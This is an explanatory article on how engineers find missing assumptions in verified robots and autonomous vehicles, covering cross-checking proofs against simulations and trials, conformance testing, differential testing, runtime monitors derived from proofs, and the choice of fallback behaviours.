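| Specification | 2 | The specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Researchers searched the verified systems for bugs for more than eight months. They looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. In one system, the proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code used a method of sending messages that can lose or repeat them. A single lost message could keep some clients from ever seeing an update. VeriDrone's throttle error was also in the connection between a verified component and the rest of the system, in this case between the monitor and the motors.

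The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can concentrate their tests there. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But they designed it after finding the bugs, so the figure doesn't predict how many it would catch in a new system.

Neither study measures how often deployed robots fail because a model left something out. The first counts statements in papers, and the second counts bugs in three research prototypes that aren't robots. Estimating the rate for robots would require the number of such failures and the hours of operation, but companies often don't publish the causes of failures, as with Waymo's recalls over towed vehicles and floodwater.

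### Three kinds of evidence about one task

A proof, a simulation and a physical experiment leave out different things, so a disagreement between them can expose an omission. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to BERT 2, a robot that picks up a table leg and offers it to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling.

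The researchers wanted to know how often the handover succeeds. They used a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of an outcome over every possible run of a model, and then compared its answer with simulations and experiments:

| Evidence | Result | What the researchers discovered |
|---|---|---|
| First formal model | Almost 100% success | Nothing yet |
| First simulator, 100 runs | 80% success | The robot can drop the leg, which the formal model left out |
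| Real robot alone, 100 attempts to grasp and carry | 3 drops | The simulator exaggerated the risk of a drop |
| Real robot with ten volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% success | The pressure sensor can miss a gentle pull, and the tracking system can lose the leg |
| Revised simulator, 500 runs | 87.8% success | The control software can crash |
| Revised formal model | 88.0% success | The first model gave the sensors too many chances |

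The last discovery took the most work. The original formal model assumed each sensor was right 95% of the time. If any sensor gave a wrong reading, the modelled robot read it again until all three agreed, so it almost never ran out of time. When the researchers replaced the 95% with failure rates from the experiment, the calculated chance of finishing in time was still almost 100%.

The problem was that the measured rates applied to whole handovers, not to single readings. If a person pulls too gently for the sensor, a second reading a moment later will probably miss the pull too. The researchers changed the model so that each sensor had only one chance per handover. They also added the 2% risk of a drop and the 0.2% risk of a software crash. The pressure sensor had failed in 7 of 98 handovers and the tracking system in 3 of 98, which gives

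(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had fitted both models to the experiment. In the simulator, for example, they lowered the minimum pulling force from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the simulated failure rate roughly matched the observed one. The disagreements were more informative, because they exposed several omissions and showed that the robot met a modest target of 60% success but not the 95% a factory might need.

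Each method also found something that another could not. The crash occurred once in 500 simulated runs, and at that rate 100 physical trials would have had only an 18% chance of including one. The formal model contained no speeds, so it couldn't be used to check a requirement that the robot start at restricted speed, which the real robot broke in 20 of 98 trials.

The experiment also had gaps. Eight of the ten volunteers had worked or studied in robotics, and all ten practised until they succeeded three times in a row. No volunteer was ever unready to take the leg, so the experiment provided no evidence about whether the robot would let go before someone was ready.

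### What a run of successes can show

The sensor that checked where people were looking never failed in the 98 handovers that reached this check. Webster and colleagues warn that this is evidence only that such failures are rare.

If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

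p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 trials without a failure, p is 4.9%, so an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 trials would be less than 5%. For the 98 handovers, the limit is 3%.

The number of trials needed rises quickly as the target failure rate falls. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the engineer needs 93 trials instead of 60 to show a failure rate below 5%.

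Engineers can use this method without knowing what might cause a failure, because a physical trial includes every feature present on the day. But the limit applies only to the conditions the trials were drawn from. Suppose a delivery robot always fails on wet floors, and 2% of its working journeys cross one. If the engineers pick 60 journeys at random from ordinary operation, there is a 30% chance that none crosses a wet floor. If they run all 60 on one dry afternoon, they are certain to miss the problem, but the formula gives the same 4.9%.

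### Searching for disagreements automatically

Physical trials are expensive, so some engineers look first for disagreements between two models. Household robots often follow plans that engineers check with a logical model. Such a model divides a kitchen into a few regions and describes each action by its conditions and effects. For instance, if the robot moves to the table, then afterwards it is at the table. Meywerk, Niedzwiecki and colleagues, in *Simulation-Based Debugging of Formal Environment Models*, compare such a model with a physics simulator:

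1. A verification program searches the robot's plan for a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen kind of result, such as a successful move.
2. The logical model gives only regions, so the method picks exact starting positions at random within them.
3. The simulator carries out the same actions from those positions.
4. If the simulator and the logical model end in different states, the method reports the disagreement.
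5. Otherwise, it tries new starting positions until it reaches a set level of confidence, then returns to the first step.

The researchers tried this on three plans for fetching items from a kitchen and found three faults in the logical model. First, after a move, the model updated the robot's position but still recorded the object as in the gripper, although a moving robot can drop what it is carrying. Second, the model did not account for an open drawer blocking the robot's path. This also exposed a fault in the plan, which left the drawer open once the robot had found the spoon. Third, the model's regions were too large. It treated every position near a drawer as equally good for seeing and reaching a spoon, but small differences in position mattered.

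Finding the first disagreement in each plan took between 1 and 12 simulation runs and less than five minutes of simulation. Simulating every combination of positions would take far longer, because the verification program picks out the action sequences that matter.

The method is less convincing when it finds no disagreement. In one case, it accepted an action sequence with 99% confidence after seven runs. By simple counting, seven runs without a disagreement show with 99% confidence only that fewer than about half of the possible starting positions lead to one. The method reaches a stronger conclusion because it assumes that the final positions vary smoothly with the starting positions, apart from random noise. That is reasonable when a robot puts down a bowl, but not when it drops one, because the bowl then ends up somewhere quite different. The conclusion was correct in this case, since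 the fault that the researchers found later could not occur in that sequence.

The simulator is also only a model. Meywerk and colleagues used a fast one with simplified physics, and they acknowledge that the simulator may sometimes be wrong. If the simulator and the model being checked both leave out a wet floor, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

### Widening a model until it fits the measurements

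Comparing a model with recordings of the real machine avoids this problem. Liu (2024) develops one way to do so in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*. The method starts from the reachable set, R(t), which contains every output that the model allows at time t. The outputs might be the positions of a robot or of a person nearby. If y(t) is the real output, the model is reachset conformant when

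y(t) ∈ R(t) for every possible run and every time t

A conformant model includes every behaviour the real system can show, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the real system. Measurements of the real system show how broad the model has to be.

A person is walking down a corridor at 1.5 metres per second. Nobody can predict exactly what they will do, so the model only sets a limit on their acceleration. If the limit is 2 metres per second squared in either direction, the person will be between 0.5 and 2.5 metres further on after one second. If a recording shows someone 2.8 metres further on, the model doesn't conform to the recording. The engineer then has to raise the limit to at least 2.6, but doesn't need to know why the person sped up.

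Liu and co-authors used a two-dimensional version of this model for a mobile robot that must never be moving when it touches a person. They compared the model with pedestrians in a video dataset. According to Liu, the robot could guarantee this without the fixed protective zones that a safety standard for personal care robots requires, and those zones would have slowed it unnecessarily. Liu also shows that for machines described by linear equations, the conformance check reduces to linear inequalities, so a computer can efficiently find the smallest widening that fits the data.

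Widening the model can account for a feature that nobody has identified. A steady wind or a weak motor shows up in the recordings as an unexplained disturbance, and the engineer enlarges the model to include it. With VeriDrone's heading fault, a quadcopter facing 180° the wrong way would have accelerated at 2 metres per second squared when commanded to brake at that rate. The model would have needed to include a disturbance of 4 metres per second squared, twice the commanded braking, and no proof of safety could have succeeded with that. The team would have learned from the failed proof that something was wrong, but not that heading was the cause.

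The definition covers every possible run, but engineers can check only the runs they have measured, so the result depends on what happens during those runs. If every recorded flight had started with the quadcopter facing the same way, the narrow model would have fitted perfectly. Liu therefore treats the check as a source of confidence rather than proof, and suggests continuing it while the robot operates.

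Widening the model also makes the robot more cautious. A single outlier, whether real or caused by a sensor error, can widen the model so much that it is no longer useful.

### Is the machine at fault, or the task?

A robot can fail a test because the task is impossible in that environment, for example when a pallet blocks the only route, but engineers usually suspect the robot. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes these failures from those the robot causes.

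AIProbe generates thousands of varied tasks in a simulator. It divides the range of each adjustable parameter, such as the size of a room or the position of an obstacle, into equal intervals and uses every interval in the tests. It then gives each task to both the agent, which is the machine's own software, and a separate planner that searches for any sequence of actions that works. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, the agent is at fault. If a thorough search finds no solution, the task is impossible.

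In the simplest test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. An agent with a correct model failed about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks, but the planner showed that all the failed tasks were impossible.

The researchers also removed information from the agents on purpose, which makes the experiment a direct test of what a missing feature does. The table gives the average number of solvable tasks that the agent failed, out of 10,000 generated tasks of both kinds:

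| Simulated task | Information removed | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava | Whether a square has lava | 0 | 2,138 |
| Sending three agents to three landmarks | Positions of the other agents | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flying a bird between pipes | Heights of the pipes | 268 | 833 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | Distance to that aircraft | 263 | 120 |

The first three results are as expected, but in the fourth, the agent failed less often without the information. Mehta and colleagues found that the aircraft agents with faulty models flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to keep them clear of collisions. An engineer who judged the aircraft agents only by their failure counts would have preferred one that lacked the distance to the other aircraft. A low failure count in one set of tests is therefore poor evidence that a model includes everything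 important.

In the bird task, the tool's planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, so nobody knows whether those were solvable. The tool also requires a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the researchers could not use it to sort the failures of a simulated walking robot.

The more basic limit is that the agent and the planner share a simulator, so AIProbe can find a feature missing from the agent, such as the lava, only if the simulator includes it. Like domain randomisation, AIProbe varies only the parameters that someone has listed. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to propose tasks that the agents would probably fail. In the aircraft task, this produced about ten times as many failures as AIProbe's method, but from a narrower range of situations.

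### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A proof can conceal an error in the model. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in differential dynamic logic, a language for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Its example is a safety controller for a driverless car that must stop before an obstacle.

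No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The model therefore includes an environment assumption. At the start of each control cycle, the obstacle may be anywhere, provided that the car still has room to stop. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the braking rate, the assumption is

d ≥ v²/(2b)

The controller in the example is faulty. It lets the car accelerate whenever the car can't reach the obstacle within the next cycle, even at full acceleration. Unlike the rule for the robot and the wall, it leaves no room to stop afterwards. With a cycle of 1 second, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and b at 3, this can happen:

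1. The car stands 1 metre from an obstacle. At full acceleration it would cover exactly 1 metre in the cycle, so the controller approves a request to accelerate at 1.8.
2. One second later, the car has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 metres per second. It has 0.1 metres left and needs 0.54 to stop.
3. A new cycle begins. The assumption rules out any obstacle closer than 0.54 metres, so the model has to put the obstacle further away.

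In the model, the obstacle always moves out of the way in time. A theorem prover therefore accepted a proof that the car never passes the obstacle, although a real car with this controller would hit a parked one. The proof contains no mistake and the assumption looks sensible, but a condition meant for newly detected obstacles also applies to one that the controller has already approached too closely.

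An inductive proof shows that a property, called the invariant, is true at the start of every cycle. The faulty proof used the invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle, or d ≥ 0. As a remedy, Selvaraj and colleagues also require that, in every state the invariant allows, certain environment behaviours that the engineer specifies remain possible, such as the obstacle staying where it is.

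The state in step 2 satisfies d ≥ 0, but the assumption does not allow the obstacle to stay there, so the faulty proof no longer passes. The engineer can try a stronger invariant, d ≥ v²/(2b), under which the obstacle can stay put. But the faulty controller breaks that invariant in step 2, so this proof correctly fails too. The researchers proved in the same theorem prover that, for a general class of control loops, meeting both conditions rules out this kind of error.

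They also describe a second error, in which the assumptions are so strict that the safety controller never has to do anything. In their example, the assumption is that the car's ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. The same faulty controller then passes because nothing tests it. A second theorem gives a condition that prevents this error.

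These checks find assumptions that are stronger than the engineer intended. They don't compare those assumptions with the real world, so a proof that passes both checks may still assume braking that is possible only on a dry road. The engineer also has to specify what the environment should be free to do, and will leave out any behaviour they haven't considered, such as an obstacle staying still.

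### What the safety standards require

Two standards for driverless vehicles deal with hazards of this kind. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken and the software works as designed. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios. They must also look for unknown ones and provide evidence that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low. Waymo probably didn't know that a towed pickup staying at an angle to the road was a hazardous scenario before its cars hit one.

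The standard leaves it to developers to set and justify a target for the remaining risk. It is hard to show by driving alone that a hazard is rare. Cruise estimated that its 2023 fault would occur at most once in 10 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that a hazard is rarer than that would take 30 million miles without an occurrence, about six times as far as Cruise's cars had driven. The software must also stay the same throughout, because an update can introduce new faults.

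The other standard, UL 4600, comes from the American safety organisation UL. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for the whole life of a vehicle that operates without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) calls this argument a safety case and defines it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

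A safety case makes developers write down why they think their evidence is sufficient, so an outside reader can notice what is missing. If the case for a driverless car is based on stopping distances, for example, the reader can ask about floods. The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) included extensive lists of prompts. These can help developers learn from other companies' accidents, but they can't include hazards that nobody in the industry has encountered.

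### Which methods can find a feature nobody has thought of?

Each method works by comparing two things, and it can reveal a missing feature only if one of the two includes that feature.

| Method | What it compares | Features it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Combining proof, simulation and experiment | Three descriptions of one task | Any feature present in one and missing from another |
| Discrepancy search | A logical model and a simulator | Features that the simulator includes |
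| Reachset conformance | A model and recordings of the real system | Any feature with a measurable effect during the recordings, but without identifying it |
| AIProbe | An agent and a planner in one simulator | Features that the simulator includes and the agent lacks |
| Extra conditions on proofs | A proof and the freedom that the environment should have | None in the real world, only assumptions that exclude too much |
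| Repeated physical trials | The machine and a target failure rate | Any feature that causes a failure during the trials |

A simulator can include a feature that its users have never considered. The handover simulator included gravity and friction, for example, so it produced dropped table legs that nobody had planned for. But engineers need physical tests to find a feature that is absent from every model. Checking a reward model before training has a similar limit, because the check covers only outcomes that someone has labelled.

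VeriDrone's three faults show that finding missing features depends heavily on the choice of physical tests. A short recording of a hover would have revealed the throttle error on any day, because the quadcopter would have sunk when the model predicted it would stay level. The wind fault would have shown up only on a windy day, and the heading fault only after a change of starting direction, which the team had no reason to try.

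This suggests using some physical trials to test changes that, according to the model, should not affect the results, such as turning the machine round, moving it to another room, running it at another time of day or asking a stranger to operate it. Sixty more flights with the quadcopter facing the same way would have lowered the statistical limit on its failure rate but revealed nothing about heading. A single flight after a quarter turn would probably have shown that heading mattered.

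## What can a system do when its assumptions fail in operation?

Even well-chosen trials will miss some features, so a machine may also need to check its assumptions about the environment while it operates. The robot on the mopped floor, for example, could compare its actual deceleration with the braking power b assumed in its proof. If a check fails, the machine switches to a simple fallback behaviour, such as braking to a stop.

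### Deriving the checks from a proof

A runtime monitor that checks the safety property itself raises the alarm only after the property has been violated. In the water tank example in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), such a monitor can detect an overflow but can't prevent it. *ModelPlex* instead derives its checks from the verified model, so the alarm goes off when the tank does something the model doesn't allow, even if nothing has spilled.

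The tank contains x litres and can hold m. A controller sets the net inflow f, in litres per second, and runs again within ε seconds. The proof requires

f ≤ (m − x)/ε

so that the tank can't overflow before the next decision. For each pair of successive measurements, the monitor has to establish whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. Searching the model for such a run would take too long during operation. A theorem prover therefore does the hard part in advance and reduces the question to arithmetic:

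- The inflow was between −1 and (m − x)/ε, where x is the earlier level.
- The new level equals x + ft, where t is the time between the measurements.
- Neither level is negative, and t is at most ε.

The prover also produces a proof that any change passing these checks is one the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer divide the work among three monitors:

| Monitor | What it checks | What a failed check means |
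|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The command, before the machine carries it out | The software chose something that the proof does not cover |
| Model monitor | The last two measurements | The real system did not behave like the model |
| Prediction monitor | Every state the machine could reach before the next check | A deviation within a stated limit could make the command unsafe |

Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 99 litres, ε is 2 seconds, and the valve lets in 0.075 litres per second more than the controller requests. If the controller requests 0.4 litres per second, the level rises to 99.95 litres instead of 99.8, and the model monitor detects the fault before the tank overflows. But the controller monitor would also have allowed a request for 0.5, which would have made the tank overflow before the next measurement.

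The prediction monitor prevents this by lowering the limit to (m − x)/ε − δ, where δ is the most by which the real inflow may exceed the requested one. If δ is 0.1, the controller may request at most 0.4, and even the largest permitted deviation only fills the tank to the brim. The engineer has to supply δ, and a leak larger than δ could still cause an overflow. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no monitor can guarantee safety if reality may differ from the model without limit.

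Mitsch and colleagues derived a controller monitor for their ground robot in the same way. It accepts a decision to brake, to stay still, or, if the nearest obstacle is far enough away, to accelerate. It also checks that no obstacle exceeds the speed limit V assumed in the proof.

### A small robot and a simulated car

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned monitors of this kind into machine code, with proofs for each step of the translation, and ran them on a small wheeled robot. The robot had a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a control cycle of up to 0.22 seconds. It was allowed to drive only if the obstacle ahead was at least 5.5 centimetres away, the distance it could cover in one cycle at full speed. In one test, a faulty controller sped up near the obstacle. The monitor intervened when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped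 about 2.6 centimetres from it.

In that test the software was wrong but the physical model was right, so the proof also covered the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues describe the fallback as only a best effort when the physical assumptions fail. Their evidence for how well it works then is unclear. They write in the main text that it kept the simulated robot safe after such failures, but in a figure caption they mention collisions caused by the environment.

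The monitor's physical check is deliberately loose. It tests only whether enough distance to the obstacle remains for the rest of the cycle, which is all the proof requires. At 20 centimetres per second, that distance is never more than 4.4 centimetres, so a small sensor error half a metre from the obstacle causes no alarm. An exact check would require the distance to shrink by precisely speed times time, and a sensor error of 3 centimetres would trip it. However, the loose check can also delay real alarms, because a robot moving faster than commanded does not trigger one until it is close to the obstacle.

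Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, tested a more realistic model on a simulated car. The car had to stay within a metre or so of a planned path and obey speed limits at set points along it. The researchers compared amateur human drivers with several automatic controllers, including three that steered in proportion to the car's error in position and direction. The table shows how often the checks failed:

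| Course | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Failed checks on commands | Failed checks on physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Slowest of the three controllers | 6.3 | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Rectangle | Fastest of the three controllers | 12.6 | 0.2% | 14% |
| Rectangle | Human | 9.9 | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Slowest of the three controllers | 4.0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Fastest of the three controllers | 4.7 | 4.7% | 11% |
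| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves | All three controllers | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 | 0.3% | 48% |

The car never violated the safety property. On the first two courses, the faster controller broke the model's assumptions more often, which the researchers describe as a trade-off between compliance and performance. On the fast curves, about two-thirds of the physical checks failed. The proof did not apply at those moments, so the evidence that the car was safe then comes only from testing. The lack of violations doesn't mean that every failed check was a false alarm, because the fallback applies the brakes after a failed check and may have prevented some violations.

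### Checking assumptions about drivers and flight paths

Assumptions about people's behaviour can make verification much faster. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruise-control program with four yes-or-no inputs, which have 16 possible combinations: whether accelerating is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Assuming that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe, leaves 10 combinations. With these assumptions, the model checker needed 355 states and less than 5 minutes, down from 949 states and about 20 minutes.

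The assumptions were written as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events can occur. The environment model used in the proof and the monitor used in operation were both generated from this formula, so the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof uses.

To test the idea, Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that the driver's accelerator always took priority. The model checker still verified that the car would brake when necessary, but only because the model excluded drivers who accelerate in danger. In a motorway simulation, such a driver could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the false assumption at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. During testing, developers can use such a report to revise the assumption and repeat the proof. On the road, the car would already be accelerating into danger when the report came. The researchers suggest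 handing control to a person or a failsafe system at that point, but their experiment only logged the error.

Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017), in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, looked for an earlier warning. They model-checked the mission software of a simulated surveillance drone and found within minutes that the drone could take off with a low battery. Simulation had missed this because the simulator always started with a full battery. The model checking assumed that when the software sends the drone to a point, the drone stays inside a tube around the straight line to that point and arrives within a set time.

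A monitor tests this assumption during each flight. If the tube is too narrow, harmless drift sets off the alarm, but if it is too wide, the planner rejects usable routes between obstacles. Desai and colleagues therefore estimated the width from more than 1,000 trajectories. Their formula gives a radius of about 1.7 metres for a horizontal flight of 10 metres. In a further test, two of 50 figure-of-eight flights violated the specification.

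The monitor calculates whether an assumption holds and by what margin. A drone that is 1.2 metres from the centre of a tube with a 1.7-metre radius has a margin of 0.5 metres. If the margin keeps shrinking, the software can slow the drone down or correct its course before the assumption fails.

### An alarm that comes too late

A robot cannot detect low grip by watching for a shrinking margin, and may not discover it until it brakes hard. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its design assumes that it can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It starts braking 16.7 metres from the wall, which is the stopping distance at that rate. But the floor is slippery, so the robot slows at only 1.8 metres per second squared and cannot stop in time.

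A monitor that compares commanded and measured deceleration detects the mismatch almost at once. But the robot now needs 27.8 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at

√(10² − 2 × 1.8 × 16.7) = 6.3 metres per second

The alarm is correct and prompt, but it doesn't help because the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, which the robot is already doing.

To stop in time, the robot must detect the floor's low grip at least 27.8 metres from the wall. It could test the grip by braking hard for 0.2 seconds when it is 30 metres away. On this floor, its speed would fall by 0.36 metres per second instead of the expected 0.6. It would then be 28.0 metres from the wall and need 25.8 metres to stop, so it could keep braking. Braking gently, at 1 metre per second squared, would not show the difference, because this floor and the expected one both provide enough grip for that.

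The test covers only the floor where the robot performs it, and the wet area may begin further on. The robot could instead approach more slowly, at 7.7 metres per second. It could then stop within 16.7 metres even on the slippery floor, but it would have to approach almost a quarter more slowly on every dry floor too.

Assumptions about obstacles are easier to test in time, because a robot can measure an obstacle's speed from a distance. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) describes a delivery robot whose proof assumes a maximum obstacle speed. If a monitor finds this assumption false, the robot enters a state from which it can brake without a collision. In the paper's example, the assumed limit is 0.2 and an obstacle reaches 0.25. If these are metres per second and the robot takes 2 seconds to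 brake, the obstacle comes only 10 centimetres closer than planned, so a robot that measures the speed from several metres away has ample room to respond.

### Monitors on a 29-gram drone

Monitoring no longer requires much hardware. *Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources*, by Baumeister, Bhaduri and colleagues, describes monitors that run on the Crazyflie, a quadcopter that weighs 29 grams and can carry about 15 grams more. Earlier monitors written in the same language, RTLola, flew on drones that can lift 200 kilograms and have room for a separate monitoring computer. The Crazyflie has no room for one, so its monitors share a single microcontroller with the flight software.

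| Monitor | What it detects | Program storage | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | The drone misses a point on its route or moves away from the next one | 13.8 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Tube | The drone strays from its planned path | 33.6 KB | 3.6 KB |
| Geofence | The drone leaves its permitted area | 32.1 KB | 0.6 KB |

Together, the three would use about 5% of the microcontroller's 92 KB of working memory. The researchers flew the drone along a series of waypoints inside a net, and it drifted visibly from its planned path.

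The timing of the alarms still matters. The waypoint monitor reports drift only after the distance to the next waypoint has increased continuously for five seconds, and in that time a drone drifting at half a metre per second moves 2.5 metres. The drone lands immediately if the geofence monitor detects that it has left its permitted area, so the fence must be far enough from the real danger zone to allow for the distance the drone travels while landing. A monitor could give an earlier warning by estimating the time until the drone reaches the fence.

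Baumeister and colleagues measured their monitors' memory use, but not how often the monitors missed a fault or raised a false alarm. Measurements of these error rates are scarce, and the failure rates for the simulated car and the 50 drone flights are only partial substitutes. To measure them properly, engineers would have to introduce known faults, count how many the monitor detects in time, and count its alarms during flights without faults.

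### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can check only what the machine measures. An unmeasured feature may still be detectable through its effect on something that is measured. For example, comparing commanded and measured motion would have exposed VeriDrone's heading fault. Some features have no measurable effect until it is too late, such as a person under a stationary car, who may not affect any of its motion sensors until the car moves.

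The monitor may also share a false assumption with the controller. Bohrer and colleagues' small robot had a laser sensor that detected obstacles about 94% of the time under typical indoor conditions. When the sensor missed one, both the controller and the monitor would have treated the way ahead as clear. The guarantees for the simulated car also assume perfect sensing.

Engineers can make a monitor less likely to share the main system's errors by giving it its own sensor. Some aircraft systems, for example, check the positions that other aircraft broadcast against a separate sensor, because a broadcast can be false. If two sensors each miss 6% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only 0.36% of the time. But fog or glare may affect both at once. A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is right. Schiaparelli's software detected that its radar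 and its attitude estimate disagreed, but kept using the wrong attitude.

False alarms are a serious problem because monitors run so often. A monitor that makes 10 checks a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the machine stops more than three times an hour. Engineers may then loosen the check or switch the monitor off.

Requiring three failed checks in a row before raising an alarm would almost eliminate false alarms if sensor errors were independent, but they often last for several readings, as Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal probably did. The requirement would also delay each real alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a system moving at 10 metres per second would travel 2 metres.

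Mitsch and Platzer treat repeated alarms from the model monitor as a sign that the model needs revision. A developer who records these alarms can find out which assumption fails and where, including in conditions that nobody thought to test.

### Choosing a fallback

Many of these systems follow the Simplex design, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a monitor rejects a complex controller's decision. The complex controller can then change with every software update while the monitor and the fallback stay the same. Bohrer and colleagues chose maximum braking as the fallback for their simulated car. Steering could have reduced the braking required, but they wanted to keep the fallback simple.

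A simple fallback still depends on assumptions, and the event that triggers it may have made them false:

| Fallback | What it assumes | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | The surface provides enough grip, and traffic behind can stop | The alarm was about low grip |
| Stay still | The place is safe to wait in | Water is rising, or the machine blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | The way is clear, including under the vehicle | The vehicle has just hit someone |
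| Land a drone | Its thrust is under control, and the ground below is clear | The alarm was about thrust |
| Cut the power | The machine comes to rest safely without it | The machine is in the air |
| Ask a person | The connection works, and someone can answer in time | A whole fleet asks at once |

A system can have several fallbacks and choose between them according to which assumption failed. If a drone's position estimate becomes unreliable, it may still be able to descend using its height sensor and gyroscopes, but flying home would require a reliable position estimate. If a wheeled robot's brakes are weak, it can steer towards open space. Each extra fallback needs its own verification, and the system can choose the wrong one if its monitor misidentifies the fault.

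### When stopping is not safe

Much of the work on ground robots aims for passive safety, which means that the robot is never moving when a collision occurs. A robot that stops directly in front of a moving forklift satisfies this property even if the forklift can't avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. The extra distance is

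Vτ + V²/(2b_o)

where V is the obstacle's maximum speed, τ its reaction time and b_o its braking power. For a forklift that moves at 2 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the robot has to leave another 2 metres. This adds assumptions about the forklift, including that its driver is paying attention.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car may have nowhere safe to stop, for example in a tunnel or on a level crossing. The designer then has to choose in advance the least dangerous way to continue, and the machine has to keep that option available. A drone over a crowd needs enough battery to reach clear ground, so its monitor should raise the alarm while it still has that much charge. Similarly, a driverless car could wait before a level crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

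### When a person can help

A human operator is rarely fast enough to prevent an imminent collision. Cruise's remote staff, for example, connected too late to stop the car from pulling over. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres during a five-second delay. The machine therefore has to reach a state it can safely maintain before the operator's judgement is of much use. A drone with 10 minutes of battery left can hover until the operator responds, unless a motor has failed.

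Once there is time, a human operator can often settle questions that the software can't, such as whether a police officer is waving cars through a junction. The operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the software's interpretation. An operator who receives only the message "side impact" may approve the software's wrong manoeuvre, while one who also has the camera images may notice a person's legs beside the car.

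Operators are also least available when one event affects many machines, as in the San Francisco power cut. The designer has to decide what the machine will do if nobody answers, and that behaviour has to stay safe for as long as the wait might last.
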